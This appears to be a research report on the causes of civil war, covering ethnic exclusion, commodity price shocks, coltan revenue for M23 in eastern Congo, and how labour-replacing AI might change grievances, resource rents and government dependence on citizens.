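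*Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?* (2025) traces the order of events in 15 cases. In each, a rebel organisation fought for an excluded ethnic group in a civil war that began between 1991 and 2021 and killed at least 1,000 people. The researchers left out groups that had already fought such a war. They checked whether, before the war broke out, there were collective demands that explicitly mentioned the group's exclusion and whether the government failed to meet them consistently.

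| Order of events | Cases |
|---|---|
| Group mobilises, government represses it and concedes nothing, war follows | Adibasi Janajati (Nepal), Albanians (Serbia-Montenegro), Armenians (Azerbaijan), Fur (Sudan), Tutsi-Banyamulenge (Zaire), Murle (South Sudan) |
| Group mobilises, government mixes concessions with force, war follows | Abkhazians (Georgia), Chechens (Russia), Serbs (Bosnia) |
| Fighting begins, group loses power, war continues or escalates | Pashtuns, Tajiks and Uzbeks (Afghanistan), Lari/Bakongo (Congo-Brazzaville), Hutu (Rwanda), Sunni Arabs (Iraq) |

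In Nepal, the government launched a police operation in November 1995 to eliminate left-wing radicals in districts that were home to the Adibasi Janajati, the country's indigenous groups. Police made random arrests and tortured, raped and killed people. The operation drove many residents to support the Maoists, who started their war the following year. In Kosovo, repression took much longer to lead to war. After mass protests in 1981, the authorities arrested or interrogated more than 500,000 people over eight years, about half the adult Albanian population. Several of those they imprisoned later founded the Kosovo Liberation Army.

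Russia treated Chechnya inconsistently. Boris Yeltsin first supported the separatist leader Dzhokhar Dudaev, then declared martial law when Dudaev proclaimed full independence in 1991. But the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, ordered the army to stay neutral, and the troops Yeltsin had sent surrendered without a fight. Chechnya governed itself for almost three years before Russia invaded. Such weak or temporary concessions gave a group time and space to organise, while the threat of force convinced its members that peaceful demands would fail.

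In the other six cases, exclusion cannot have been the original cause. The Hutu held power in Rwanda when the civil war began in 1990, and lost it when Tutsi forces conquered the country in 1994. Their defeated army fled to Zaire with its weapons and was raiding Rwanda within months. In Iraq, the Sunni insurgency began in 2003, but the main Sunni party didn't leave the cabinet until late 2004, in protest at the government's assault on insurgents in Falluja.

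Iraq also shows that the answer depends on what counts as grievance. Some Sunnis fought partly because they expected the Shia majority to dominate them. The researchers did not count this as grievance over exclusion, because any group fighting to keep power could claim the same fear. That rule is reasonable, but fear of future exclusion can still motivate people to fight.

Six out of 15 is a lot, given that the researchers chose cases where the theory ought to work. A regression that recorded only an excluded group and a new war would count all 15 as evidence that exclusion causes war. When the researchers removed the doubtful cases and repeated an earlier statistical analysis, the link between exclusion and war became somewhat weaker but remained significant. So exclusion probably causes some civil wars, though the published estimates of its effect may be a bit too high. Exclusion that results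 from a war may also give people a reason to keep fighting.

The nine supporting cases come from research that covered only groups that went to war, so they cannot show how often exclusion, protest and repression end without war. Grievance was also not the only factor. Rwanda's government was heavily involved in the Tutsi-Banyamulenge rebellion, and Nepal's Maoist leaders came from the dominant Hindu groups, while many of their fighters came from excluded groups.

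### How weak states create both motive and opportunity

Seven of the nine governments had fairly little coercive capacity, meaning the strength and skill to police and repress. Fearon and Laitin treated a weak state as an opportunity for rebels. These cases suggest that a weak state also creates grievances.

Nepal's police had poor equipment, no counterinsurgency training and little control over the districts where the Maoists were strongest. They could not identify the rebels, so they attacked the population at large. Sudan's government relied on Arab militias to fight the Fur and let the militias act with impunity. Both states were able to terrorise civilians but were too weak to destroy the rebels.

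In the joining condition, such violence raises G and lowers r. A rebel commander in Darfur explained that "we were fighting for our lives," which describes self-defence as much as a demand for cabinet seats. The state's weakness also reduces the number of fighters a rebellion needs to survive. One underlying condition therefore changes both motive and opportunity, so a regression that tries to estimate their separate effects may be misleading.

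The 2010 study by Cederman and colleagues gives some statistical evidence that the two work together. Larger excluded groups, which have more potential recruits, were more likely to rebel. Among groups in government, size made no clear difference, though that comparison is based on only 27 conflicts. *Power Mismatch and Civil Conflict* (Morelli, Ogliari and Hong, 2023) used machine learning to estimate the military strength of ethnic groups in Africa and the Middle East. It found that the imbalance between a group's military and political power was crucial to how likely it was to fight.

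Frank (2026), in *Reconceptualizing Conflict Emergence*, searched for such combinations more broadly. Frank trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on ten common indicators of grievance and opportunity. A tree might check a country's income first and consider ethnic exclusion only if income is low, so the method can find interactions that nobody specified in advance. Frank then calculated how much each indicator raised or lowered each war's predicted risk, and grouped wars with similar patterns.

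Frank identifies eight typical routes to war, labelled economic crisis, opportunity, grievances, weak state capacity, oil, bad neighbourhood, climate and large population. Most combined several risk factors, and Frank concludes that grievance and opportunity reinforce each other. Angry people are easier to recruit, and a larger rebel group has a better chance of winning, which attracts more recruits.

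The conclusion is plausible, but the method does not establish it. The calculations explain why the model made a prediction, which may differ from why a war began. For example, the method put the wars in Chechnya in the climate group, although Frank describes them as separatist conflicts. Frank also acknowledges that many indicators, including low income, can represent either side, and a random forest is no better than a regression at distinguishing which.

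Other forecasting work suggests that researchers should pay more attention to what governments and their opponents do shortly before a war. In *Forecasting Civil Wars*, Blair and Sambanis (2020) used theories of how conflicts escalate and data on political events to build a model that forecast onsets with high accuracy over unusually short periods. This fits the 15 cases, where the government's response helped turn a long-standing grievance into a war. Vision of Humanity's *Predicting civil conflict* is more sceptical about grievance because ethnic differences and income inequality were not among its ten best predictors of conflict, though neither measures whether a group is shut out of power.

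### When would AI create this kind of grievance?

AI would create this kind of grievance only if the losses it caused, or control over it, were divided along group lines. The people affected would also have to see the result as unjust and blame the government. No study has observed AI doing this, so what follows is inference from the earlier wars.

If AI took over the work that supported one ethnic group's home region, the group would fall further below the national average, which the evidence above links to wars over territory. If every group lost work at about the same rate, inequality between individuals could grow enormously while inequality between groups stayed the same. There is weaker evidence that this would lead to civil war. Buhaug and colleagues found that individual inequality raised the risk of non-ethnic wars, but not when they used Fearon and Laitin's list.

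Members of a group could also lose their jobs while the group still has ministers in government. The Ethnic Power Relations data would not count that group as excluded, because the coding rules ignore indirect discrimination through schools or the labour market. The threefold risk is therefore not evidence about the effect of job losses on their own. The studies of economic inequality are more relevant, but they use output from a single year, on the assumption that gaps between groups change slowly. Labour-replacing AI could change those gaps within a few years.

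Control of AI might affect the risk of civil war more than lost jobs do. Rulers often need soldiers, officials and taxpayers from groups other than their own, which gives them a reason to share power. If AI could do that work and produce most of the state's revenue, a ruling group would lose much less by expelling the others from power. The expelled groups would then have the kind of recent loss of power that was associated with a fivefold risk of conflict, though the same technology might make it harder for them to rebel. Today's AI can do some of a ministry's paperwork but cannot replace an army, so most rulers still depend on people they might prefer to exclude.

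## Do changes in income and resource prices cause fighting?

Yes, but whether a price increase raises or reduces fighting depends on the product. Fighting tends to fall in areas that grow a crop when its world price rises, and to increase in areas where companies extract oil when the oil price rises. Most of this evidence concerns wars already under way, and researchers disagree more about whether price changes start new ones.

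### Why researchers study world prices

Poor countries have more civil wars, but they also tend to have weaker governments, and war makes countries poorer, so the correlation alone doesn't show that low income causes fighting. Rigterink (2010), in *Natural resources and civil conflict*, describes a similar problem with the usual measure of resource dependence, which is commodity exports as a share of output. When people expect a war, businesses that can leave do so, but mines and oil wells have to stay. Output falls, and commodity exports make up a larger share of what remains. The threat of war can therefore increase measured resource dependence even if resources had nothing to do with the threat.

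Researchers can avoid most of this difficulty by studying changes in world prices. If a frost in Brazil raises the world price of coffee, coffee farmers in Uganda earn more for a reason unrelated to Uganda's own risk of war. Researchers call this a natural experiment. They compare the change in violence in places that grow a lot of coffee with the change over the same years in places that grow little. This removes the effects of fixed differences between the places, such as mountains, and of anything that affected them all equally in the same year.

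This method is good at showing that a price change affected fighting, but much worse at showing why. A higher oil price increases the value of what rebels can steal, but it also gives the government more money for soldiers and may anger people who live near the wells and receive none of the proceeds. Rigterink lists several such grievances, including pollution and harsh treatment of resource-rich regions that might try to secede.

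### How a boom can increase fighting

Higher incomes can reduce fighting because people give up more by joining an armed group (the opportunity-cost effect). They can also increase fighting because there is more to seize (the rapacity effect).

*Workers, Warriors, and Criminals* (Dal Bó and Dal Bó, 2008) models when each effect should outweigh the other. In the model, a country sells two products at world prices it cannot influence. One industry, such as oil, uses a lot of capital and few workers, while the other, such as coffee, does the reverse. People can work in either industry or live by seizing part of what everyone else earns. As more people fight, they take a larger share in total, but each gets less because they compete for the same loot.

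People move between working and fighting until both pay equally well. Let N be the number of people who could work, F the number who fight instead, w the wage, K the amount of capital and c the return on each unit of capital. If A(F) is the share of income that fighters take, the balance comes where

A(F) / F = w / (wN + cK)

The right-hand side is one worker's wage as a fraction of what the whole country would earn if nobody fought. When that fraction falls, more people fight.

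Suppose there are 100 people and 100 units of capital, and A(F) = 0.01√F. If a worker and a unit of capital earn the same amount, four people fight, and they take 2% of income. If the return on capital doubles while the wage stays the same, nine people fight. If the wage and the return on capital both double, the country is twice as rich, but four people still fight. In this model, economic growth reduces fighting only if wages rise faster than returns on capital.

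If the price of oil rises, oil companies expand and coffee farms shrink. The farms release many workers and little capital, while the oil companies mostly need capital. Wages therefore fall relative to the return on capital, the total value of what fighters could take grows, and more people fight. If the price of coffee rises instead, farms compete for workers, wages rise faster than that total value, and fewer people fight.

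The result holds only if fighting uses more labour, relative to capital, than the economy as a whole. It holds whether the fighters are many small gangs or one guerrilla army that taxes a territory. However, the model leaves out grievance and doesn't distinguish thieves from rebels. It predicts how many people will live by seizing things, which is not quite the same as predicting a civil war.

### Coffee and oil in Colombia

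Dal Bó and Dal Bó cite a test of their idea in Colombia by the economists Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas, who published the final version in 2013. Dube and Vargas used records of more than 21,000 violent events in over 950 municipalities between 1988 and 2005. Left-wing guerrillas were fighting the government and right-wing paramilitaries, who often cooperated with the army.

Coffee is a good example of a labour-intensive product. Colombian farmers mostly grow it on small plots and hire workers to pick it by hand, and it provided about 30% of rural jobs in 1997. The world price then fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003. Dube and Vargas estimate that, compared with places that grew no coffee, the average coffee-growing municipality had:

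- 18% more guerrilla attacks
- 31% more paramilitary attacks
- 22% more clashes
- 14% more deaths.

Wages and working hours also fell more in coffee areas, as they should if the opportunity-cost explanation is right. Dube and Vargas considered whether the violence came from farmers switching to coca, the raw material of cocaine, but satellite images showed no extra coca planting in coffee areas.

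The difference between the two armed movements is interesting. The paramilitaries reportedly paid regular wages above the legal minimum, while the FARC, the largest guerrilla group, usually gave its members food and clothing but no regular pay. If people were joining for a living, we might expect paramilitary violence to increase more when coffee work dried up, and it did. (This is only suggestive, since the groups differed in many other ways.)

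Oil had the opposite effect. Its price rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005, which led to an estimated 14% more paramilitary attacks in the average oil-producing municipality. By law, these municipalities received royalties in proportion to the value of their oil. Armed groups took some of this money by threatening officials or forcing them to award contracts to particular companies. They also stole oil by drilling into pipelines. When the price rose, municipal revenue went up, and so did kidnappings of politicians and other leaders. This is some of the clearest evidence of greed in the strict sense, because violence rose with revenue and some of the violence targeted the people who controlled that revenue.

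The coffee result is weaker evidence about motives. A coffee picker who loses work has less to give up by joining an armed group, but may also blame the government for the loss. In either case, lower wages would be followed by more violence.

Colombia's war had also been going on since the 1960s. Dube and Vargas therefore show how prices affect the amount and location of violence in an existing war. They compare municipalities with each other, so the extra attacks they find in coffee areas may include some that armed groups would otherwise have carried out elsewhere.

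### No effect on new wars?

By contrast, Bazzi and Blattman (2014), in *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, studied whole countries and found that changes in export prices had no effect on whether new conflicts began, even when the changes were large and the country was already at high risk. Rising prices were weakly linked to shorter and less deadly wars. If more state revenue mainly tempted people to seize the state, we would expect the opposite. They suggest that higher prices give governments more revenue to fight insurgents and individuals less reason to keep fighting.

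Some earlier studies had found that wars became more common when export prices rose, while others had found that rising prices sharply reduced the risk of new conflicts. In a 2011 draft of their paper, Bazzi and Blattman showed that these results changed with the definition of conflict, the countries included and the statistical model. They suspected that errors and a preference for publishing striking results had distorted the field.

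Studying whole countries has drawbacks, though. The argument works only if a change in export prices reaches people's incomes, which Bazzi and Blattman call a crucial first stage. Dube and Vargas could check this with local wages. A national price index may also combine products whose effects on fighting cancel out, such as coffee and oil.

### Combining the studies

*Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2020) uses a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies, to test whether the type of product explains the disagreement. The researchers searched 3,346 records and found 46 natural experiments based on commodity prices. They could put the results of 37 of these on a common scale, which gave them 88 estimates.

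Blair and colleagues tested the opportunity-cost and rapacity effects, and whether it matters how lootable a product is, meaning how easily an armed group can extract, carry and sell it. Diamonds scattered along a riverbed are typically lootable because unskilled workers can dig them up, a fighter can carry a valuable quantity in a pocket, and governments can't easily fence off the whole river. The researchers used mining method as a proxy for lootability. They treated artisanal minerals, which people mine by hand or with simple tools, as lootable, and minerals from large commercial mines as not lootable.

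The estimates in the table show how many standard deviations conflict changes when the price rises by one standard deviation, which is the typical size of a fluctuation. The fixed-effects estimate is the average for the studies in the sample, with more weight on precise ones. The random-effects model assumes that the true effect varies from place to place and estimates the average across such places, so its estimate is the better guide to places nobody has studied.

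| Product | Estimates | Fixed-effects model | Random-effects model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm products | 45 | −0.021 (p < 0.001) | −0.009 (p = 0.165) |
| Oil and gas | 13 | 0.010 (p = 0.001) | 0.010 (p = 0.001) |
| Artisanal minerals | 16 | 0.004 (p = 0.027) | 0.004 (p = 0.071) |
| Commercial minerals | 4 | 0.000 (p = 0.896) | 0.003 (p = 0.402) |
| Several types combined | 10 | 0.004 (p = 0.592) | 0.006 (p = 0.726) |
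| Average of all types | 88 | −0.001 (p = 0.619) | 0.004 (p = 0.223) |

Overall, price rises made no difference to conflict. This is evidence against the simplest version of the rapacity effect, in which anything that makes a territory more valuable leads to more fighting over it. But price rises for farm products and oil had opposite effects, as Dal Bó and Dal Bó predicted. Artisanal mining employs many people and its products are also easy to loot, so in theory either effect could be larger. The looting effect seems to be slightly larger.

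These effects are very small on the standard scale, but they can still matter. Prices sometimes move a lot, and attacks are rare in most places, so a small absolute change can be a large percentage change. Blair and colleagues calculate that a 190% rise in coffee prices from 1993 to 1998 would have reduced attacks in the coffee areas of Peru and Colombia by 55%, and that a 116% rise in oil prices from 1998 to 2000 would have increased paramilitary attacks in Colombia's oil areas by about 16%.

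The farm result is less certain than the first column of the table suggests. In the random-effects model, the estimated effect shrinks by more than half and could be due to chance. The model also estimates that the true effect varies a lot between settings. If this variation follows a normal distribution, as the model assumes, higher farm prices would increase conflict in roughly 39% of settings.

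Some of the variation fits the theory, because not all farming is labour-intensive. Blair and colleagues cite research in which higher banana prices led to more conflict only where large plantations grew the fruit, and research on Afghanistan that describes wheat as relatively capital-intensive. But they didn't measure how much labour each crop needed, so this could be an explanation found after the fact.

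The effect of a price change also depends on who buys the crop. In *The Economic Origins of Conflict in Africa*, Eoin McGuirk and Marshall Burke find that higher food prices reduced fighting over territory in areas that grow food, but increased violence aimed at taking food and other output. They argue that farmers earn more and become less willing to serve as soldiers, while people who buy most of their food become poorer and have more reason to steal it. In areas that grow no crops, both kinds of violence increased.

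The disagreement about farm prices comes entirely from studies that compare areas within countries. In studies of whole countries, both models give −0.021. In the local studies, the random-effects estimate is −0.001, which is practically zero. So the whole-country evidence is more consistent, even though the best-known study of that kind, by Bazzi and Blattman, found no effect on new conflicts.

### Most of these studies are not about how wars start

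Blair and colleagues combined studies of whether a conflict starts, whether one is present and how intense it is. They also re-estimated their results leaving out each type in turn. Leaving out the studies of whether a conflict starts removed only 20 of the 88 estimates, including eight on farm products, two on oil and gas and one on artisanal minerals. Two of the farm-price studies are about piracy.

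Blair and colleagues found no clear difference between the types of study, but with so few estimates they could easily have missed one. The result for artisanal minerals is especially weak evidence about the start of wars. When they left out studies of intensity, six estimates remained and the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero (p = 0.382), which fits Ross's earlier conclusion that gems tend to prolong wars rather than start them. The effect also became indistinguishable from zero when they limited the influence of the most precise studies.

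There is therefore fairly good evidence that valuable, easily stolen resources intensify existing wars, but only weak evidence that a sudden rise in their price starts new ones.

### Why the choice of price index matters

Whether farm prices appear to affect the start of large wars depends partly on how each country's export prices are calculated. Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, calculated them in different ways using the data that Bazzi and Blattman had used, which covered 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007.

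For a country that exports several products, researchers use a price index that averages the products' prices, weighting each by its share of exports. Bazzi and Blattman updated the weights every year, using each product's average share from two to four years earlier. Ciccone argues that the weights should stay fixed, because otherwise the index can change even when prices don't.

For example, suppose coffee costs twice as much as it did in some base year and cotton costs the same. Coffee makes up 80% of a country's farm exports and cotton 20%. Unrest then drives people off the coffee farms, and the shares become 50% each. The standard index, which averages the logarithms of prices, drops by about 19%, even though neither price moved. A researcher would record a fall in prices followed by a war, although the early stages of the conflict caused the apparent fall. In other cases the error could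 hide a real effect. Using older export shares doesn't fully solve this, because political trouble can disrupt farming years before a war officially begins.

Using fixed weights, Ciccone found that higher farm prices made civil war less likely. A rise of one standard deviation over three years, or roughly 20%, reduced the yearly risk of a new civil war by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points, about 30% of the usual risk. The effect was larger in sub-Saharan Africa after 1980, where a similar calculation gives a reduction of about 1.6 points from a usual risk of 2.6%. With weights that changed over time, none of the effects of farm prices was statistically significant.

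Ciccone's argument for fixed weights is convincing, because the aim is to isolate the effect of prices. But fixed weights can become outdated. The main analysis for 1957 to 2007 uses export shares that are either from 1980 or averaged over the whole period, and many countries' exports changed a great deal in that time. An index based only on each country's main farm export also uses fixed weights, and it showed no clear effect over the full period. Ciccone argues that this is because one crop is too rough a measure for countries that export several.

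The statistical evidence is moderate. The main results have p-values of 0.030 and 0.034, but several others fall between 0.05 and 0.10, which Ciccone counts as significant. The estimates with changing weights were also negative but smaller, so in some samples the gap between the methods could partly be chance. Ciccone dates the start of a civil war to the year it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths. Some wars counted as new must therefore have been smaller conflicts that grew, so the finding may partly reflect escalation.

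Even so, this is better evidence for the opportunity-cost effect than a comparison of rich and poor countries. It also suggests that income's effect on the risk of war does not depend only on a country's long-standing institutions, because a government's administration and roads change little in three years. Fearon and Laitin's emphasis on state strength could still be right, since higher farm prices can also bring the government more tax revenue.

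Ciccone found that mineral and oil prices mostly had no significant effect on the start of civil wars. That analysis combined all these products in one index, which could hide different effects, for example if onshore oil encourages conflict and offshore oil doesn't.

### From coffee prices to AI

In Dal Bó and Dal Bó's model, a new technology that benefits capital-intensive industries has the same effect as a higher price for their products. AI that increased returns to the owners of computers and robots faster than it increased wages should therefore lead to more fighting, even if the country became richer. AI that made farm workers more productive and raised their pay should reduce fighting. These predictions come from theory, since the natural experiments all tested changes in the prices of existing goods, not new technologies.

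Some of the price changes in these studies were large, but they could reverse. Coffee prices, for example, rose steeply in the mid-1990s and then collapsed. A coffee farmer may be able to wait for prices to recover, but someone whose skills have permanently lost their value cannot. Labour-replacing AI could also reduce wages much further than a typical fall in crop prices does, and nobody knows whether the relationship between income and fighting would stay the same after such a large drop. Blair and colleagues note that their studies measure conflict at about the same time as the price change, so they would miss slower effects, such as oil revenue gradually weakening a government because it no longer needs to collect taxes.

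Income per head in the countries in their meta-analysis averaged about 40% of the world average. This makes the evidence more relevant to poor countries, where most civil wars happen, but we should be cautious about applying it to rich countries with strong police forces and unemployment benefits. Present AI has probably had little effect on wages in coffee-growing villages.

The theory depends on fighting being more labour-intensive than the rest of the economy, and labour-replacing AI could also affect whether that condition holds. If AI replaced workers in most industries but armed groups still needed people, the difference would grow, and falling wages would make recruits cheaper just as there was more to gain from fighting. If machines largely replaced fighters as well, the condition might no longer hold, and the theory would then no longer predict more fighting as wages fell.

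## Would AI create wealth worth fighting over?

AI hardware already adds some value to minerals that armed groups tax. Higher prices for those minerals would probably do more to intensify existing wars than to start new ones. Income from AI itself could become far larger than the income from these minerals, but rebels would find it hard to seize. It would more likely affect civil war by changing how much money governments have and how much they depend on their people for it.

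Income from materials and income from AI can both include rent. The rent from materials goes to whoever controls a mine or the road out of it, while the rent from AI goes to the owners of chips, data centres and models, and to the governments that tax them.

### What could an armed group take?

The price studies suggest that the danger depends on how lootable an asset is, how many workers it needs and where it is.

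| Asset | Lootability | Labour needed | Location | Likely effect on fighting if its value rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artisanal tantalum and gold | High | High | Scattered rural sites | Small increase, mainly in existing wars |
| Industrial copper and cobalt | Low, because the ore is bulky and needs processing | Low | A few large mines | No clear change |
| Onshore oil and gas | Moderate, through theft from pipelines and extortion | Low | Wells and pipelines on land | Increase |
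| Offshore oil and gas | Very low | Low | At sea | Decrease |
| Data centres | Very low | Very low once built | Mostly rich countries | Little change, or a decrease if they fund the government |
| AI chips | Easy to carry but hard to reach | Very low in use | Inside guarded buildings | Little change |
| Taxes on AI firms | None, unless the group captures the state | Very low | Wherever the firms pay tax | Decrease if the money strengthens the government, increase if it makes the state a more tempting prize |

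The last column is inference. For minerals and oil, it is based on the effects of past price changes, which may not predict the effects of future ones. For the three AI rows, it is based only on their resemblance to assets that researchers have studied, because there is no evidence about how they affect conflict.

Cobalt, which is used mainly in batteries, shows how much control a government can have over an industrial mineral. *Congo resumes cobalt export ban as prices slide* (Lazenby, 2026) reports that the government of the Democratic Republic of Congo, the world's largest supplier, decided to suspend all cobalt exports from 30 November 2026 because prices were falling. The ban would achieve little if thousands of people could carry cobalt over the border themselves.

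Rebels can take industrial assets too, once they hold enough territory. The UN's *Midterm report of the Group of Experts* (2025) describes how M23, the main rebel movement in eastern Congo, seized the Twangiza industrial gold mine. M23 has its own courts, tax offices and security forces, so it can exploit assets that a roaming band of fighters could not.

### Coltan at Rubaya

The clearest link between AI hardware and a current civil war is Rubaya, a mining area in eastern Congo. Miners there dig coltan by hand. This ore contains tantalum, a metal used in capacitors, which are small components that regulate the flow of electricity in a circuit. M23, a rebel group led by members of the Tutsi minority and supported by Rwanda, took the area after heavy fighting in April 2024, according to Reuters' *Congo rebels muddy minerals market with illegal Rwanda exports, says UN report* (2025).

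Bintou Keita, then head of the UN mission in Congo, told the Security Council that M23's production tax at Rubaya brought in about $300,000 a month (MyJoyOnline). UN experts later raised the estimate to at least $800,000 a month from taxes on production and trade (allAfrica). M23 had set up a mining ministry, and its patrols made sure miners sold only to authorised traders. At least 150 tonnes of coltan went illegally to Rwanda in 2024, where it mixed with Rwandan production. The campaign group Global Witness has since traced more than 2,000 tonnes of smuggled coltan into global electronics supply chains (republished by allAfrica, 2026).

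The higher estimate is $9.6 million a year, a lot of money in a very poor region but not enough to pay for a war on this scale. The Tamil Tigers spent at least twenty times as much. In September and October 2025, M23 announced that 16,787 recruits had finished training, a figure the UN experts could not verify. Divided among them, the Rubaya taxes would provide about $570 each per year. *Violence for Sale* (Behalal, 2026) describes M23 and Rwandan forces using drones, anti-aircraft systems and precision missiles, and attributes this increase in capability to Rwandan support. However, the Rubaya figure leaves out any profit from smuggling and all income from other mines. By late 2025, M23 controlled nearly half of South Kivu province's output of coltan and tin ore.

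Tantalum prices have risen sharply since then. The ore cost between $70 and $85 a pound for most of the past 15 years, according to Yicai Global's *AI Demand, African Supply Disruptions Send Tantalum Prices Higher* (2026). The price began to climb in August 2025 and ended the year a little above $100. Early in 2026, floods and tunnel collapses at Rubaya reportedly killed more than 200 miners, 70 of them children. The price reached about $150 by 19 February, according to Argus' *Ta prices surge on capacitor demand, tight supply* (2026). By late March it was $280 in Kigali, Rwanda, according to MMTA's *Rubaya and the tantalum market*. By September it had fallen to between $220 and $235.

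The world produces about 2,500 tonnes of tantalum a year, according to TrendForce, and Rubaya normally supplies about 15% of it. By a rough calculation, that much ore would sell for roughly $80 million a year at the old price and $230 million at the September price. If M23 kept taxing the same share of the value, its revenue from the ore would rise from $9.6 million to about $28 million.

But the collapses that pushed up the price of coltan also shut the Rubaya mine, so M23 may have earned less from it when coltan was most valuable. The 2026 price rise is also a poor natural experiment, because events at Rubaya caused much of it.

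The timing also makes it less likely that the AI boom drew M23 to the mine. The movement took up arms again in late 2021 and captured Rubaya more than a year before prices began to rise.

### How much of the demand comes from AI?

AI accounts for some of the growth in demand for tantalum, but published figures allow only a rough guess at how much. *Bulletin No. 195* (2026), from the tantalum trade association T.I.C., lists investment in AI infrastructure among the important drivers. Capacitors make up about a third of tantalum use. According to Argus' *Q&A* (2025), AI servers mostly need tantalum capacitors made with a conductive polymer, and the biggest market for these is notebook computers.

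Estimates of how many tantalum capacitors AI hardware contains differ widely. A former chief technology officer of the capacitor maker Yageo told Argus that the boards for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, carry up to 25. Yicai Global cites a brokerage's estimate of 3,000 to 5,000 in a server with Nvidia's newer GB200, compared with 30 to 50 in an ordinary server. (The GB200 figure covers a whole server, which can hold many chips, so the two are not directly comparable.)

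Suppose, for illustration, that each capacitor contains a tenth of a gram of tantalum. Ten million AI boards with 25 capacitors each would need 25 tonnes, or 1% of world production. A million servers with 5,000 each would need 500 tonnes, or 20%. But 500 tonnes would be more than half of the tantalum in all capacitors, which is hard to reconcile with notebooks being the largest market for polymer tantalum capacitors. The true share is probably much closer to 1%, though it is growing, and chip factories also use tantalum in other ways.

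In an analysis published by MMTA, a trade association for minor metals, two consultants attribute the 2026 price rise to several causes. Demand from AI and electric vehicles had already made the market tight. Chinese refiners, which keep little ore in stock, then had to replace more than a fifth of their supply when Rubaya closed, while the Chinese government was building up a reserve. AI therefore helps explain why losing one mine had such a large effect.

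Mineral rents can also disappear quickly. Tantalum reached about $350 a pound during the dotcom boom, then fell to about $15 by mid-2002. If prices stay high, manufacturers have a strong reason to redesign their products to avoid using tantalum.

### Is M23 fighting for the coltan?

Behalal argues that M23 appears to be advancing for economic reasons, including access to valuable minerals and secure trade routes. The government's side profits too. Its allies include local militias that run their own illegal tax systems, and Congolese troops have tried to make money from illegal timber.

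But M23 also has political aims. Bloomberg's *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at ‘unprecedented levels’, UN says* (2025) reported that the group says it is protecting Congolese Tutsi. Its leaders have told UN experts and others that they want to govern an autonomous region. Radio Okapi's *RDC : l’ONU décrit l’AFC/M23 comme un mouvement politico-militaire aux ambitions politiques* (2026) summarises the experts' most recent findings, which describe a parallel administration and a long-term political project. Mining taxes are consistent with both plunder and political aims, because a movement also needs revenue to govern a region.

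Some of M23's fighters may have neither motive. The UN experts found that M23 systematically rounded up men and boys and forced them to join. Radio Okapi's *Amnesty dénonce des exactions du M23 contre des mineurs dans l’Est* (2026) reports that Amnesty International also documented forced labour and the forced recruitment of artisanal miners. The joining condition is about people who choose to join, so it does not apply to these recruits. Higher coltan prices could still help M23 expand its army by giving it money to pay the people who guard and train forced recruits.

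### Is AI more like offshore oil?

Higher oil prices seem to increase fighting only where rebels can reach the oil. Andersen, Nordvik and Tesei (2022), in *Oil Price Shocks and Conflict Escalation*, studied 132 countries between 1962 and 2009. When the price rose, conflict tended to escalate in countries with mainly onshore oil and to subside in countries with mainly offshore oil.

They attribute the difference to who can use the money to fight. Governments earn revenue from oil both on land and at sea, but rebels can also profit from oil on land by tapping pipelines, kidnapping engineers and extorting companies. Few rebels can attack a platform at sea. Consistent with this, higher prices were associated with more and stronger rebel groups in the onshore countries, and with stronger governments in the offshore ones. The explanation is convincing because the same price change had opposite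 effects, which would be hard to explain if oil wealth simply made people greedier or more resentful. Like most of the price studies, this one is mainly about whether conflicts grow, so it is weaker evidence about how they start.

A guarded data centre, like an offshore platform, employs few people, and rebels who captured it would struggle to make money from it. They would need a steady supply of electricity, cooling, spare parts, network connections and software, and the owner could cut off remote access and move the work to another site.

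Like diamonds, advanced AI chips are valuable for their size. One chip can sell for tens of thousands of dollars, and one person could carry several out of a data centre. But an army needs a regular income, which a diamond field can provide for years. A group that empties a data centre has nothing left to steal, and the chips lose value as newer ones appear.

The comparison is weaker in one respect. Data centres are on land and depend on power lines and cables that almost anyone can damage, so an armed group might make money by threatening them, as Colombian groups did with oil. (Whether people would attack data centres for political reasons is a separate question, which a later section discusses.)

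Offshore oil seems to reduce conflict because it pays for the government's forces. AI that belongs to foreign companies may not have the same effect. If a country's people and businesses use AI from data centres abroad, local rebels cannot seize it, but the government may not be able to tax it to pay for its forces either.

Even where the government collects the money, a secure income makes control of the government more valuable. Fearon's idea that oil turns the state into a tempting prize would also apply to AI revenue. Generals and ministers are usually best placed to take that prize, so the result might be a coup or a split within the regime. Either could lead to civil war, but cheap rebel recruits would matter less than in a fight over a coltan mine.

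### The intelligence curse

AI revenue could also give people a grievance by making governments less interested in their welfare. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) call this the "intelligence curse", by analogy with the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poor growth and high poverty. Their argument concerns labour-replacing AI and goes as follows:

1. Governments pay for schools, roads and courts partly because productive people pay more tax. They also need to keep people reasonably satisfied, since people can vote them out or revolt.
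2. AI becomes able to do most work more cheaply than people. Companies stop hiring, and government revenue comes mainly from the companies that own AI and the things it needs, such as energy and chips.
3. Spending on people's education and health no longer brings in much revenue. A government that keeps it up may fall behind rivals that put the money into AI.
4. People without wages have little bargaining power. They cannot threaten to strike, and they have less money with which to organise, so they struggle to make the government change course.

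Drago and Laine expect this to be worse than the resource curse. Oil eventually runs out, and governments that depend on it still need people to staff their ministries and armies. AI would keep improving and could replace the officials and soldiers too.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about tax. According to the summary in *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper on taxing the use of AI, governments respond to their citizens because human activity drives the economy. If AI took over that role, governments would no longer need their citizens' support and would become much less responsive to them. This could happen through many separate decisions to replace workers, without any ruler planning it.

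Irwin and colleagues use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood to show how far taxes on work could shrink. The most that a government could raise from them, as a share of the country's output, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when tax rates rise. If ε is 0.5 and capital receives 40% of income, the upper limit is 46% of output. If capital receives 90%, the limit falls to under 10%. Governments usually collect much less than the maximum, but the maximum clearly falls as capital's share rises. To keep its revenue, a government would have to tax capital or consumption instead.

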